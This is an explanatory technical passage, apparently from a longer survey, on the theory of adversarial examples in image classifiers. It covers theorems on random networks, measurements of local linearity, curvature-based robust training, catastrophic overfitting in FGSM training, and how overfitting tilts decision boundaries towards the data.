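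They inferred from this that there is a tension between making a network easy to train and making it resistant to attack. Near-linear networks train well because a small change in a weight has a steady, predictable effect. In their view, the same property lets small changes in the input alter the output enough to fool the network. They thought better optimisation methods might avoid the tension, because a network with a hidden layer can in principle represent a function that stays constant around each training image. A linear classifier can't do this if the images belong to different classes. The evidence for the tension is mostly that attempts to avoid it with the methods of 2014 failed. It can't be a strict law, because adversarial training made maxout networks much harder to fool although they remained piecewise linear.

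### Theorems about random networks

Since 2020, several groups have proved that networks with random weights, like those typically used to start training, have adversarial examples close to almost any input. An untrained network has no task and can't give wrong answers, so "adversarial example" here means a nearby input whose score has the opposite sign.

Let x have d features and an L2 length of √d, so that a typical feature is about 1 in size. For a random linear score w·x with typical weights of about 1/√d, the gradient w has a length of about 1. The score is also typically about 1 in size, because its terms largely cancel. A step of length 1 against the gradient is therefore roughly enough to reverse the score's sign. This step is 1/√d of the length of x, or 3.6% for an MNIST image and 0.26% for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. The theorems extend this calculation to networks.

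Daniely and Schacham proved the first such result for L2 perturbations. Their attack lowers the score in very small steps, recomputing the gradient each time, so it works as long as the gradient never becomes too small. They showed that only a few of the neurons that were clearly on at the start can switch off within the distance the attack needs. They also showed that if each layer is much narrower than the one before, the weight matrices still pass on a substantial gradient after losing many of their columns. The proof allows the gradient to change direction along the way, so it doesn't require the network to be nearly linear.

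Bubeck and colleagues proved that a single step along the gradient is enough to attack a network with one hidden layer, and their argument depends on the network being nearly linear. Suppose the step would change the score by −1.2 if the score were linear. The percentage error in that prediction is at most the percentage by which the gradient changes along the step. If the gradient changes by no more than 10% of its length, the score falls by between 1.08 and 1.32, which is enough to make a score of 1 negative.

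To show that the gradient changes so little, they looked at the curvature. A network with k hidden neurons has the score

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aₗ ψ(wₗ·x)

where ψ is the activation, wₗ holds the input weights of neuron l, and each output weight aₗ is randomly 1 or −1. If ψ is smooth, the matrix of second derivatives is

(1/√k) Σ aₗ ψ″(wₗ·x) wₗwₗᵀ

Each neuron curves the score only along its own weight vector. These vectors point in different random directions, and the random signs make much of the curvature cancel, so the curvature in any direction is at most about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Moving the input a distance R therefore changes the gradient by at most about R/√d, while the gradient's length is about 1. The score is close to linear over any distance much shorter than √d, and the attacker needs to move the input only a distance of about 1.

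A ReLU's slope jumps at zero, so it has no second derivative there. For ReLU networks, the proof therefore counts the neurons that switch on or off as the input moves. A typical neuron's weighted sum is about 1, and moving the input a distance R changes that sum by only about R/√d, where d is the number of input features. For an input with 150,528 features and a move of length 1, the bound on the chance that a given neuron switches is about 1.3%.

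In simulations with one hidden layer, a single gradient step reversed the sign of the output for every sampled input once d and k were both larger than about 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way at larger sizes. For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues noted that a step along Σ aₗwₗ would work in place of a gradient step. That direction doesn't depend on the input, so the same perturbation can fool the network on many inputs.

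*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to networks with any fixed number of layers. Small changes to the gradient in one layer can grow in the next, so the paper tracks these changes layer by layer. The narrowest layer up to each point is crucial because it limits how many independent ways a perturbation can affect later layers.

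They also found that extreme depth removes the effect. If the network has at least d³ layers and the layers are wide enough, then with a probability of at least 90% it gives nearly the same score to every input of a given length, so no perturbation that preserves the length reverses the score's sign. This robustness is useless because the network barely distinguishes between inputs. It arises because a random ReLU layer reduces the angle between any two inputs. Two inputs at 90° come out at about 71° after one wide layer and 60° after two, and eventually all inputs point in nearly the same direction.

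*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width. The earlier limits had left open the possibility that very wide networks, which theorists understand best, were safer. Montanari and Wu also needed linearity only along the gradient, rather than in every direction around the input. The gradient is hard to analyze because it depends on the same random weights as the score. They got around this by noting that knowing the sums in the first layer fixes the weights only along the direction of x, so the rest can be treated as freshly drawn.

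| Theorem | Layers | Width | Activation | Attack | Size of change relative to input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fixed number | Each layer much narrower than the last | ReLU | Many tiny steps | About 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also somewhat greater than d | Smooth or ReLU | One step | About 1/√d |
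| Bartlett and colleagues | Fixed number | No layer exponentially wider than another | ReLU | One step | About 1/√d, times a factor that grows with depth |
| Montanari and Wu | Fixed number | Any, provided it grows with d | Almost any continuous function | One step | Slightly more than 1/√d |

All four theorems concern L2 perturbations along the gradient itself, so strictly they apply to the L2 counterpart of FGSM and not to FGSM's sign step.

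### Convolutional networks

The theorems in the table are about fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, but image classifiers are often convolutional. Daniely (2025) proved in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples, using an argument that doesn't rely on linearity. The simplest case is an activation such as tanh, for which reversing the sign of the network's input reverses the sign of its output. Among all rotated copies of an input, exactly half of those with a non-zero output therefore have a positive output. In high dimensions, a set containing half of all rotations has almost every other rotation close to it, so nearly every input has a close neighbour whose output has the opposite sign.

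This weakens the case for linearity as the reason adversarial examples exist, at least in random networks. But Daniely's proof gives no method for finding them. Montanari and Wu note that earlier arguments of this type also explain why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why a simple gradient step finds them. Near-linearity explains why the gradient step works.

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) supplied the missing method, a single gradient step. They proved that, with at least 95% probability, this step reverses the sign of a random convolutional network's score, and that the relative change to the input is again about one over the square root of the number of inputs. No attack on a random linear classifier can do substantially better. Their proof requires a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation, which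 excludes ReLU, although they expect similar ideas to work for it.

Both convolutional results also assume many channels (the separate values stored at each position), and the required number grows with the logarithm of the number of positions. A colour photograph has only three channels, so the theorems probably don't apply to ordinary images without modification. They don't cover trained weights or the attention layers of transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

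### From random to trained weights

Training could weaken the argument in two ways. It pushes the score on each training example to be large and have the correct sign, whereas the theorems rely on a score of about 1. It also makes the weights depend on one another and on the data, which may remove the random cancellations that keep the curvature small. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks remain nearly linear.

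Some theorems cover trained networks, but only under narrow conditions. Montanari and Wu describe one by Vardi and colleagues for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If the trained network classifies every training example correctly, and there are no more than √d examples, where d is the number of input dimensions, the network is vulnerable. For MNIST images, that would mean at most 28 training examples, while the MNIST training set has 60,000.

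Some experiments suggest that trained networks keep some properties of their random start. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to separate odd from even MNIST digits, after scaling each image to a length of √784 = 28. For most of 1,000 test images, gradient descent found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units, which is small compared with the image's length but somewhat more than the distance of about 1 for a random linear score. The √n growth in gradients that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured on enlarged photographs also supports this idea.

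In a linear classifier with two classes, every input of the same class has the same best perturbation. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* that a random ReLU network with one hidden layer has a looser version of this property. If one computes gradient perturbations for many inputs, a linear classifier can perfectly separate those for one class from those for the other. The direction that separates them is, up to sign and scale, the input-independent direction that Bubeck and colleagues found. The result also holds if training moves the weights only slightly.

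They then trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. With a small learning rate, which keeps each change to the weights small, the perturbations remained almost linearly separable throughout training, and a linear classifier fitted to the perturbations of training images also worked on those of test images. With a larger learning rate, or with other attacks, the perturbations were not perfectly separable but were still much easier to classify than the photographs. Trained networks therefore seem to share attack directions across images, as a linear model would. A nonlinear score could also have this property, so the experiment doesn't show how close to linear the score is as an input moves in one of those directions.

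## Measurements that contradict the linear account

The success of FGSM is only indirect evidence that trained networks are nearly linear around an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested this directly by calculating exactly how many linear pieces of a ReLU network lie between an image and its adversarial version, and how much the slope changes along the way.

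### Counting the linear pieces

Their method, ExactLine, follows a straight line through the input space from a point Q to a point R. In the first layer, each neuron's weighted sum changes at a constant rate along the line. If the sum is q at the start and r at the end, it passes through zero at the fraction

α = −q/(r − q)

of the way from Q to R. If α is between 0 and 1, the neuron switches on or off at that point. Between neighbouring switching points the layer is linear, so it turns each segment of the line into another straight segment. The method then repeats the calculation on every segment for the next layer. It finds every change of slope, while a check of sample points along the line could miss some.

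Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a tiny network that scores loan applicants by age and income. An applicant aged 20 earns $30,000 and expects to earn $50,000 at 30. Along the line between those two points, one neuron's sum rises from −1 to 2 and the other's falls from 4 to −2. The first neuron switches on a third of the way along and the second switches off at two thirds, so the line has three pieces. In three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a line from a black image to a test photograph averaged between about 2,600 and 14,000 pieces, depending on the network.

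One test of the linear account used straight lines from test images to FGSM versions that the network misclassified. Under the interpretation tested, the account requires both ends of each line to lie on the same linear piece, but they were many pieces apart. Attack directions also crossed more pieces than random directions did over the same distance, with a median ratio for normally trained networks of 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10. The difference was clearer for the photographs in CIFAR-10, where the lower quartile was 1.60, than for the digits in MNIST, where it was 0.99 and about a quarter of the attack directions crossed no more pieces than random ones.

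The number of pieces doesn't measure how much their slopes differ. A polygon with a thousand equal sides, for example, turns by only about a third of a degree at each corner. Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the same-piece requirement was stricter than necessary for the linear account, so they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradient on every later piece, giving longer pieces more weight. The average difference was over 250%. They concluded that the central assumption of the linear account is false.

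### What FGSM needs from the gradient

FGSM can work even if the gradient changes between the original input and the perturbed one. The total change in loss is the sum of the changes along the straight path between the two inputs, and each of these depends only on the gradient's component in the attack direction. The attack raises the loss as long as that component is positive on average along the path.

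An average difference of 250% is compatible with this. Suppose that the starting gradient has length 1, that the attacker moves along it (as in an L2 attack), and that the difference is the length of the change in the gradient. Three very different later gradients would all give 250%:

| Later gradient | Rate at which the loss changes along the attack |
|---|---|
| 3.5 times the starting gradient | 3.5 |
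| The starting gradient plus a perpendicular part of length 2.5 | 1 |
| −1.5 times the starting gradient | −1.5 |

In the first case, the attack does better than the linear formula predicts. In the second, it does exactly as well as predicted, even though the gradient has turned by 68°. In the third, it has the opposite of its intended effect.

Some of the difference may also come from the loss rather than the network's scores. In the earlier example with 784 pixels, the attack lowered the probability p of the true class from 0.88 to 0.13. The loss gradient, which is proportional to 1 − p, therefore grew by more than 600%, even though the score was exactly linear.

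The measurements by Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore rule out exact linearity, but they don't show whether the starting gradient is still a useful guide for the attacker. Comparing one-step and many-step attacks is a better test, because extra steps would gain the attacker little if the scores were linear. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) reports both kinds of attack on a normally trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a max-norm budget of 4/255. After FGSM, which takes one step, the network still classified 38.0% of the images correctly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps within the budget, like the 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues, and 20 steps reduced accuracy to 0.2%.

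Nearly every image therefore had an adversarial example within the budget. The starting gradient alone was enough to find one for about three images in five, but for most of the rest, the attacker had to recompute the gradient during the attack. This suggests that the starting gradient is a useful guide, but that the network is not close to linear over the whole distance.

### Robust networks are often more linear

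Goodfellow and colleagues expected that networks would need to be less linear to resist attacks. Measurements mostly suggest the opposite, that networks that resist attacks are more linear than normally trained ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the linear pieces in networks trained adversarially with PGD and in networks trained with DiffAI, a method that uses computed bounds on the effect of every perturbation within the budget. The table gives the median ratio of pieces in a normally trained network to pieces in a robust one, along FGSM directions.

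| Robust training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAI | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| PGD | 0.88 | 1.48 |

On CIFAR-10, the upper quartile for DiffAI was 4.94, which is the basis for the claim that robust networks have up to five times fewer pieces. But on MNIST, the PGD-trained network had slightly more pieces than the normal one, so robustness doesn't always come with fewer pieces.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead measured curvature, which is how fast the gradient of the loss changes. They gave trained ResNet-18 networks a few more rounds of training on adversarial examples, using CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. At 100 test images, they estimated the curvature in each of the 3,072 principal directions of the input space. They used a small but finite distance because the scores of a ReLU network have no curvature within a single linear piece. The extra training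 greatly reduced the curvature.

It also nearly removed PGD's advantage over FGSM. With the same budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy was now 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under 20-step PGD. The robust network fit the linear account better than the vulnerable one had.

### Constant slopes and steep slopes

A linear function has the same slope everywhere, but that slope can be any size. Linearity and the size of the slope affect robustness differently, as four invented classifiers with a single input can illustrate. Each gives the original input a score of 1 and misclassifies an altered input when the score falls below zero. The attacker changes the input by t.

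| Score after a change of t | Slope at the start | Shape | Smallest change that reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 2t | Gentle | Straight | 0.5 |
| 1 − 20t | Steep | Straight | 0.05 |
| 1 − 2t − 30t² | Gentle | Bends down | 0.15 |
| 1 − 20t + 150t² | Steep | Bends up | None |

The first two classifiers are perfectly linear, but the second is ten times easier to fool. The third starts with the same gentle slope as the first but is more than three times easier to fool, because it gets steeper as the input moves. The fourth starts as steep as the second, but its score levels off at 0.33 and rises again. People once hoped non-linearity would provide this protection. It is harder to achieve in an image with thousands of pixels, because the score has to level off in every direction the attacker might choose.

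Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived a formula that contains both effects. Let c be the increase in loss needed to cause an error, g the gradient of the loss and ν its largest curvature. If the loss is close to quadratic near the image, the L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example is at least

(‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, this minimum is close to 1 when there is almost no curvature. It falls to 0.5 when ν = 4 and to 0.2 when ν = 40. Doubling the gradient when there is almost no curvature also halves the minimum, to about 0.5. Reducing either steepness or curvature can therefore make a network more robust in the worst case.

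### Training networks to be locally linear

Adversarial training might make a network robust in some other way and reduce the curvature only as a side effect. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reduced the curvature directly, without training on adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, adds to the loss ℓ a multiple of

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

where z is a vector of length 1 in the FGSM direction and h sets the distance over which the gradient should stay the same. They chose this direction because the loss usually curves strongly along it.

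On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, 20 rounds of CURE raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for full adversarial training. CURE therefore achieved most of the gain from adversarial training, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.9% to 81.2%.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, used a different measure of non-linearity. They defined γ as the largest gap, over all perturbations δ within the budget, between the true loss and the loss that the gradient at the image predicts. It follows that

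|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ

The first term on the right measures steepness, and the second measures non-linearity. The paper's regulariser, LLR, penalises both. Each training step includes a short search for the perturbation at which the linear prediction is worst, and the penalty applies to both terms at that perturbation.

On CIFAR-10, LLR reached a robust accuracy of 52.81% at 8/255, against 49.79% for adversarial training of the same network. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, LLR reached 47.0% at 4/255 and adversarial training reached 39.7%. LLR used 2 search steps per update where adversarial training used 30, which cut the training time from 36 hours to 7. At 16/255, every method tested had a robust accuracy below 8%.

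High robust accuracy can mean only that the attack was too weak. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, and used it to retest 49 published models. It lowered the robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points. The locally linear networks did well by comparison:

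| CIFAR-10 network, budget 8/255 | Robust accuracy as first reported | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 33.70% |
| CURE, WideResNet | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| LLR, WideResNet | 52.81% | 52.84% |

LLR was the only one of the 49 models whose accuracy AutoAttack didn't lower. These gains in robustness are therefore real.

It is less clear that linearity produced them. CURE and LLR act on the loss, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues argued about the score. The loss can curve even when the score is linear. For a linear classifier with logistic loss, a step that changes the predicted probability p by Δp changes the gradient by a vector of length |Δp| × ‖w‖, and CURE's penalty is the square of this length. The score is already linear, so training can reduce the penalty only by making p less sensitive to the input, for example by shrinking the weights.

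Qin and colleagues proved a related result for neural networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. If the loss is well approximated by a certain quadratic function, then

|δ·∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √(2γ/p)

For an image whose true class has a probability of 0.9, a γ of 0.1 limits the steepness term to 0.47, and a γ of 0.001 limits it to 0.047. Penalising γ, which measures the non-linearity of the loss, therefore also makes the loss's slope shallower. In one experiment, penalising γ alone with two search steps still gave a robust accuracy of 44.5%.

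This means the results contradict the linear account less than they first seem to. The score shift in that account, ε‖w‖₁, measures steepness, and it still explains well why a steep, nearly linear network is easy to fool. But the results do contradict the idea that linearity itself is the defect and that robust networks must be more curved.

Later work has treated steepness and curvature separately. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives upper limits on a network's curvature from limits on the curvature of its layers, and uses them to guarantee robustness within a certain distance and as a regulariser. The calculation is simplest when no layer increases the distance between two inputs, which is a limit on steepness. The network's curvature limit is then the sum of the layers' curvature limits.

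### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with FGSM takes much less computation than training with PGD because it needs only one attack step per update. But it can fail suddenly, which shows that sharp non-linearity near the data gives no real protection.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 using plain FGSM with a perturbation budget of 8/255. It classified 85.18% of clean test images correctly but 0.00% under PGD, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting. Starting each FGSM step from a random point within the budget raised robust accuracy to 44.01%. Lengthening the step to 10/255 raised it further to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 returned it to zero.

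Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked the collapse in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM. For about 23 epochs (passes through the training data), the network became more robust, and PGD raised its loss by at most 5% more than FGSM did. Then its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

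Gradient alignment measures local linearity as the average cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget around it. It is 1 for a linear loss and about 0 when the two gradients are unrelated. It dropped sharply at the moment of collapse.

An invented score of 1 − 40t + 200t², where t is the step size, shows how a network can pass the FGSM test and still be vulnerable. At the original input, the slope points towards a lower score. An FGSM step of 0.2 overshoots the region where the score is negative and returns it to 1, while a step of 0.1 would have lowered it to −1. Training on FGSM examples checks only the two ends of the step, so the loss does not penalize the error in between. Making the network less steep would also lower the loss at the far end, and something like this seems to happen early in training.

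Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found this pattern in real networks. They varied the FGSM step size on a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but fell sharply at 2/255, even though the smaller step changes the image much less. Before the collapse, the loss was roughly linear around the images.

They also found an early warning of the collapse, which is a change in the gradient's direction between the start and end of an attack step. Single-step training already computes both gradients, so comparing them takes almost no extra computation. In one run, the gradients began to diverge at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Their training method uses this kind of comparison to adjust the size of the attack steps, and it prevented the collapse in all their tests.

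Qin and colleagues saw the same failure when they trained networks with PGD attacks of one or two steps, which gave a γ of around 10 and robust accuracy of 0.0%. With four, eight or sixteen steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%.

Researchers disagree about why a random starting point helps. Wong and colleagues thought it exposes the network to a greater variety of perturbations, since plain FGSM changes every pixel by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with a ten-step attack that was also restricted to changing each pixel by exactly ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% without the restriction.

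"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" argues that a random start helps FGSM training because it shortens the average perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. As the paper predicted, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% robust accuracy, against 45.60% with a random start, when training was stopped before any collapse. A random start did not prevent the collapse at larger budgets, and robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. The paper's remedy, GradAlign, rewards high gradient alignment during training, and it prevented the collapse at the larger budgets tested.

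Despite its name, "catastrophic overfitting" does not support the overfitting account, because the network has fitted the attack too closely, not the training data. As Wong and colleagues reported, robust accuracy drops to 0% even on the training data, which an overfitted model should handle well, while accuracy on clean test images stays high. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) makes the same distinction and shows that another single-step attack also causes the collapse.

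The collapse doesn't require excess parameters either. Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed it in a network with one convolutional layer and only a few filters (its shared sets of weights). A single filter could be enough to make the network highly non-linear near an image. The collapse also differs from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images while it keeps improving on training images.

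### Controlled experiments on the causes

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tried to test several proposed causes by changing one factor at a time. For linearity, they trained small ReLU networks on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay and attacked them with FGSM at increasing strengths. The accuracy curves kept crossing, so no amount of weight decay gave the best accuracy at every attack strength, but the confidence curves were clearly separated. Li and colleagues concluded that linearity is related to high confidence in wrong answers, but that the experiment couldn't show it causes the errors.

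But the experiment doesn't really vary linearity. Weight decay makes the scores less steep, but a ReLU network is piecewise linear whatever the size of its weights. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor would lower the network's confidence without moving the decision boundary. This could explain why the effect appeared in the confidence curves but not the accuracy curves.

In another test, they replaced the softmax output with an independent output for each class, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done in their noise test. This lowered the model's confidence under attack. Accuracy was higher than with softmax against weak attacks but lower once ε exceeded 0.1.

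Li and colleagues then also replaced the linear weights in the final layer with units similar to RBF units. These networks kept higher accuracy under strong attacks and became less confident as the attacks grew stronger. This is the study's best evidence that linear components matter. But the researchers used FGSM because it is weak and makes differences easy to see, and a network that has undergone catastrophic overfitting can resist FGSM yet have no robustness to PGD. So the new units might only make the gradient less useful to a single-step attack.

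The other experiments varied the data. Robustness on MNIST fell as the number of digit classes rose from two to ten, even when the total number of training images stayed at 10,000. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues removed the training images that ten simple classifiers had all misclassified. The resulting network was somewhat more robust, and slightly less accurate on clean images, than one trained after removing the same number at random.

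Their final comparison kept the network (a ResNet-50), the image size and the number of classes the same, and changed how far apart the classes were:

| Classes | Distances between images | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 11 photo-editing styles applied to the same photographs | Often larger within a class than between classes | Lowest |
| 11 ImageNet categories | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Random pixels from 11 separate brightness bands | Larger between classes than within a class | Highest |

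Making the brightness bands overlap reduced robustness again. The ordering agrees with the earlier calculation for linear classifiers, in which vulnerability depends on how much evidence each feature carries. Neighbouring bands differ by about 23 brightness levels at every pixel, so to fool a classifier that uses average brightness, an attacker would have to shift the whole image by about 12 levels. An editing style may change most pixels much less than that. The number of inputs and the type of network can't explain the ordering, because they were the same in all three cases. The sizes of the gaps are less certain, because Li and colleagues measured robustness only with FGSM.

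## How overfitting tilts a decision boundary towards the data

If a robust network can be more linear than a vulnerable one, linearity alone can't determine how close the decision boundary comes to the data. Tanay and Griffin proposed that overfitting also contributes. Real images fill only a thin region of the space of all possible images. A boundary has to cross this region in the right place to separate the classes, but no training image constrains it outside the region. The boundary can therefore tilt so close to the data that a small step out of the region crosses it. Random noise of the same size rarely pushes an image across the boundary, because the effects of the changes to individual pixels mostly cancel.

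### The deviation angle

Tanay and Griffin developed this idea for linear classifiers. The centroid of a class is the average of its images, and a nearest-centroid classifier assigns each image to the class with the closer centroid. If the centroids of classes I and J are i and j, the boundary of this classifier lies halfway between them, perpendicular to the line joining them. For any other linear classifier, the deviation angle θ is the angle between its weight vector w and the direction j − i.

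Reflecting an image across the decision boundary produces a mirror image at the same distance on the other side, which the classifier assigns to the opposite class with the same confidence. Tanay and Griffin used this to define a strict test, in which a boundary has no adversarial examples if mirroring turns images of each class into images of the other. For a classifier that separates 3s from 7s, the mirror image of a 3 should look like a 7. If it still looks like a 3, it is an adversarial example, because the classifier labels it a 7.

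Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, showed how the deviation angle determines the average distance to the boundary. Let ŵ be the weight vector scaled to length 1 and b′ the constant b scaled by the same factor. The signed distance from x to the boundary is then ŵ·x + b′, which is positive on J's side. The average distance is ŵ·j + b′ for class J and −(ŵ·i + b′) for class I, with misclassified images counting as negative. If the classes are the same size, b′ cancels and the overall average is

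½ŵ·(j − i) = ½‖j − i‖ cos θ

This is an L2 distance. It is largest for the nearest-centroid classifier, where θ is 0, and approaches zero as θ approaches 90°.

An invented two-pixel example shows how this distance can shrink without making the classifier less accurate. Each pixel's value is its difference from mid-grey, every image in J is (1, 0), and every image in I is (−1, 0). The second pixel never varies, so any boundary through the origin with θ below 90° classifies every image correctly.

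| Deviation angle | Distance from (1, 0) to the boundary | Mirror image of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | (−1, 0) |
| 45° | 0.71 | (0, −1) |
| 81° | 0.16 | (0.95, −0.31) |

At 0° the mirror image is a real member of the other class. At 81° it is almost the original.

The first boundary has weights (1, 0) and the third has weights (1, 6.3). The extra weight multiplies a pixel that is always zero in clean images, so it raises the L2 norm of the weights from 1 to 6.4 without changing the clean scores. An L2 attacker with the same budget can therefore shift the score 6.4 times as far. The uneven weights on copied pixels in the earlier example also raised the norm without changing the clean scores, because exact copies are always equal in clean images.

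### The cost of tilting

In real data most directions vary at least a little, so tilting the boundary changes some classifications. Tanay and Griffin derived the cost for normally distributed data centred on the boundary. Let the variance be v along the direction of tilt and V across it. If the boundary turns from an angle θ₁ to θ₂, the share of inputs that change class is

(1/π) × [arctan(√(v/V) tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v/V) tan θ₁)]

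In their example, v is 10⁻⁶ and V is 1, and the boundary turns from 9° to 81°. Since √(v/V) is 0.001, the two arctangents are about 0.0063 and 0.0002, and the share is 0.2%. If the tilt is at right angles to the centroid direction and the boundary deviates in no other way, these angles are also the deviation angles. The average distance to the boundary then falls by a factor of cos 9°/cos 81°, which is 6.3. The same formulas show what happens if the boundary turns further:

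| Tilt from 9° to | Inputs that change class | Fall in average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 81° | 0.2% | 6.3-fold |
| 89° | 1.8% | 57-fold |
| 89.9° | 17% | 570-fold |

Tilting the boundary therefore barely reduces accuracy up to a point, but tilting it further reduces accuracy substantially. The loss would probably be smaller with well-separated classes, because few inputs would lie near the boundary.

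So if the data have directions of low variance, almost any accurate linear classifier has a counterpart that is nearly as accurate but far easier to fool. This doesn't explain why training would produce the more vulnerable one.

### How a few odd images tilt the boundary

Tanay and Griffin's answer is that training tilts the boundary to fit noisy examples. They tested this with support vector machines (SVMs), which find the weights that minimise

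½‖w‖² + C × (total penalty)

The penalty for an image is max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), where y is 1 or −1 depending on the class, so an image incurs a penalty if it lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. A small C means strong regularisation, because the classifier can leave some training images misclassified to keep its weights small. This is called a soft margin, whereas a hard margin allows no training errors.

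The boundary in the two-pixel example tilts if we add two odd images, a member of J at (−1, 0.2) and a member of I at (1, −0.2). The first pixel alone would misclassify both, and only the second can correct this. If there are many ordinary images, the best weights are (1, 0.4C) for C up to 25 and (1, 10) for larger C. At C = 1 the boundary tilts by 22° and still misclassifies both odd images. At C = 25 it classifies every image correctly, but it tilts by 84° and is only 0.1 from the ordinary images, compared with 1 when there is no tilt.

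An SVM is designed to keep its boundary away from the data, and no other boundary that fits all the images here is further from the nearest one. But Tanay and Griffin point out that maximising this smallest distance can make the average distance very small. They compare this to "data piling", which statisticians had described in SVMs trained on few examples with many features.

### Images with no adversarial examples

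Tanay and Griffin tested whether linearity alone causes vulnerability by creating two classes of 100 × 100 images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear SVM on 5,000 images of each class, and it classified new images perfectly. Its weights were near zero on the left and equal on the right, like those of the nearest-centroid classifier. Moving an image along the gradient turned its right half from black through grey to white, so its mirror image across the boundary really did belong to the other class.

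This linear classifier has 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples, so linear behaviour in high dimensions is not sufficient to produce them. Tanay and Griffin admit that the problem is very artificial. It is also as favourable to the classifier as possible, because each of the 5,000 pixels on the right identifies the class by itself. An attacker with a max-norm budget would have to change all of them by 0.5 to reach the boundary.

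They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise but kept the class labels. No classifier can do better than chance on those images, so the lowest possible test error is 2.5%.

| Training | Training error | Deviation angle, as a share of a right angle | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft margin | 2.2% | 0.032 (about 3°) | Very weak |
| Hard margin | 0% | 0.97 (about 87°) | Strong |

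By the formula, the average distance to the boundary was about 21 times smaller with the hard margin. The hard-margin SVM had found a direction that happened to separate the noise images by label, but this separation did not carry over to new images. The perturbations that fooled it were barely visible and looked like fine-grained noise, much like those that fool large image networks.

This is the clearest evidence that overfitting makes linear models vulnerable to evasion, because the two classifiers differed only in their regularisation. Both were linear, had the same number of inputs and learned from the same kind of data.

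### Threes and sevens at seven levels of regularisation

Tanay and Griffin repeated the test on MNIST 3s and 7s, increasing C from 10⁻⁵ to 10 in tenfold steps. The deviation angle rose almost linearly with the logarithm of C, from 0.048 of a right angle (4°) at the strongest regularisation to 0.92 (83°) at the weakest. The formula implies that this reduced the average distance to the boundary about 8-fold. Test error was lowest at C = 0.01. From C = 0.1 upwards the classifier overfitted, with training error approaching zero while test error rose.

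At the strongest regularisation, the weights looked like the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7. As regularisation weakened, they took on other broad, smooth patterns, and once overfitting began they turned into high-frequency noise.

To check that the boundary was tilting along directions of low variance, Tanay and Griffin set aside the centroid direction and sorted the other 783 directions by how much the training images varied along them. Up to C = 0.01, the remaining weight was mostly on directions of high variance. At C = 0.01, the weight on each group of directions closely followed the standard deviation of the data there. Above that, the weight moved towards directions of low variance. It never moved to directions with no variance, because fitting an unusual image requires a direction in which that image differs from the others.

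A 2018 follow-up paper extended the experiment to every pair of digits, with 81 levels of regularisation for each. The boundary again tilted towards directions of low variance as regularisation weakened. The amount of tilt depended on how hard the digits were to tell apart, and the paper suggests comparing 7s and 9s with 0s and 1s to see this.

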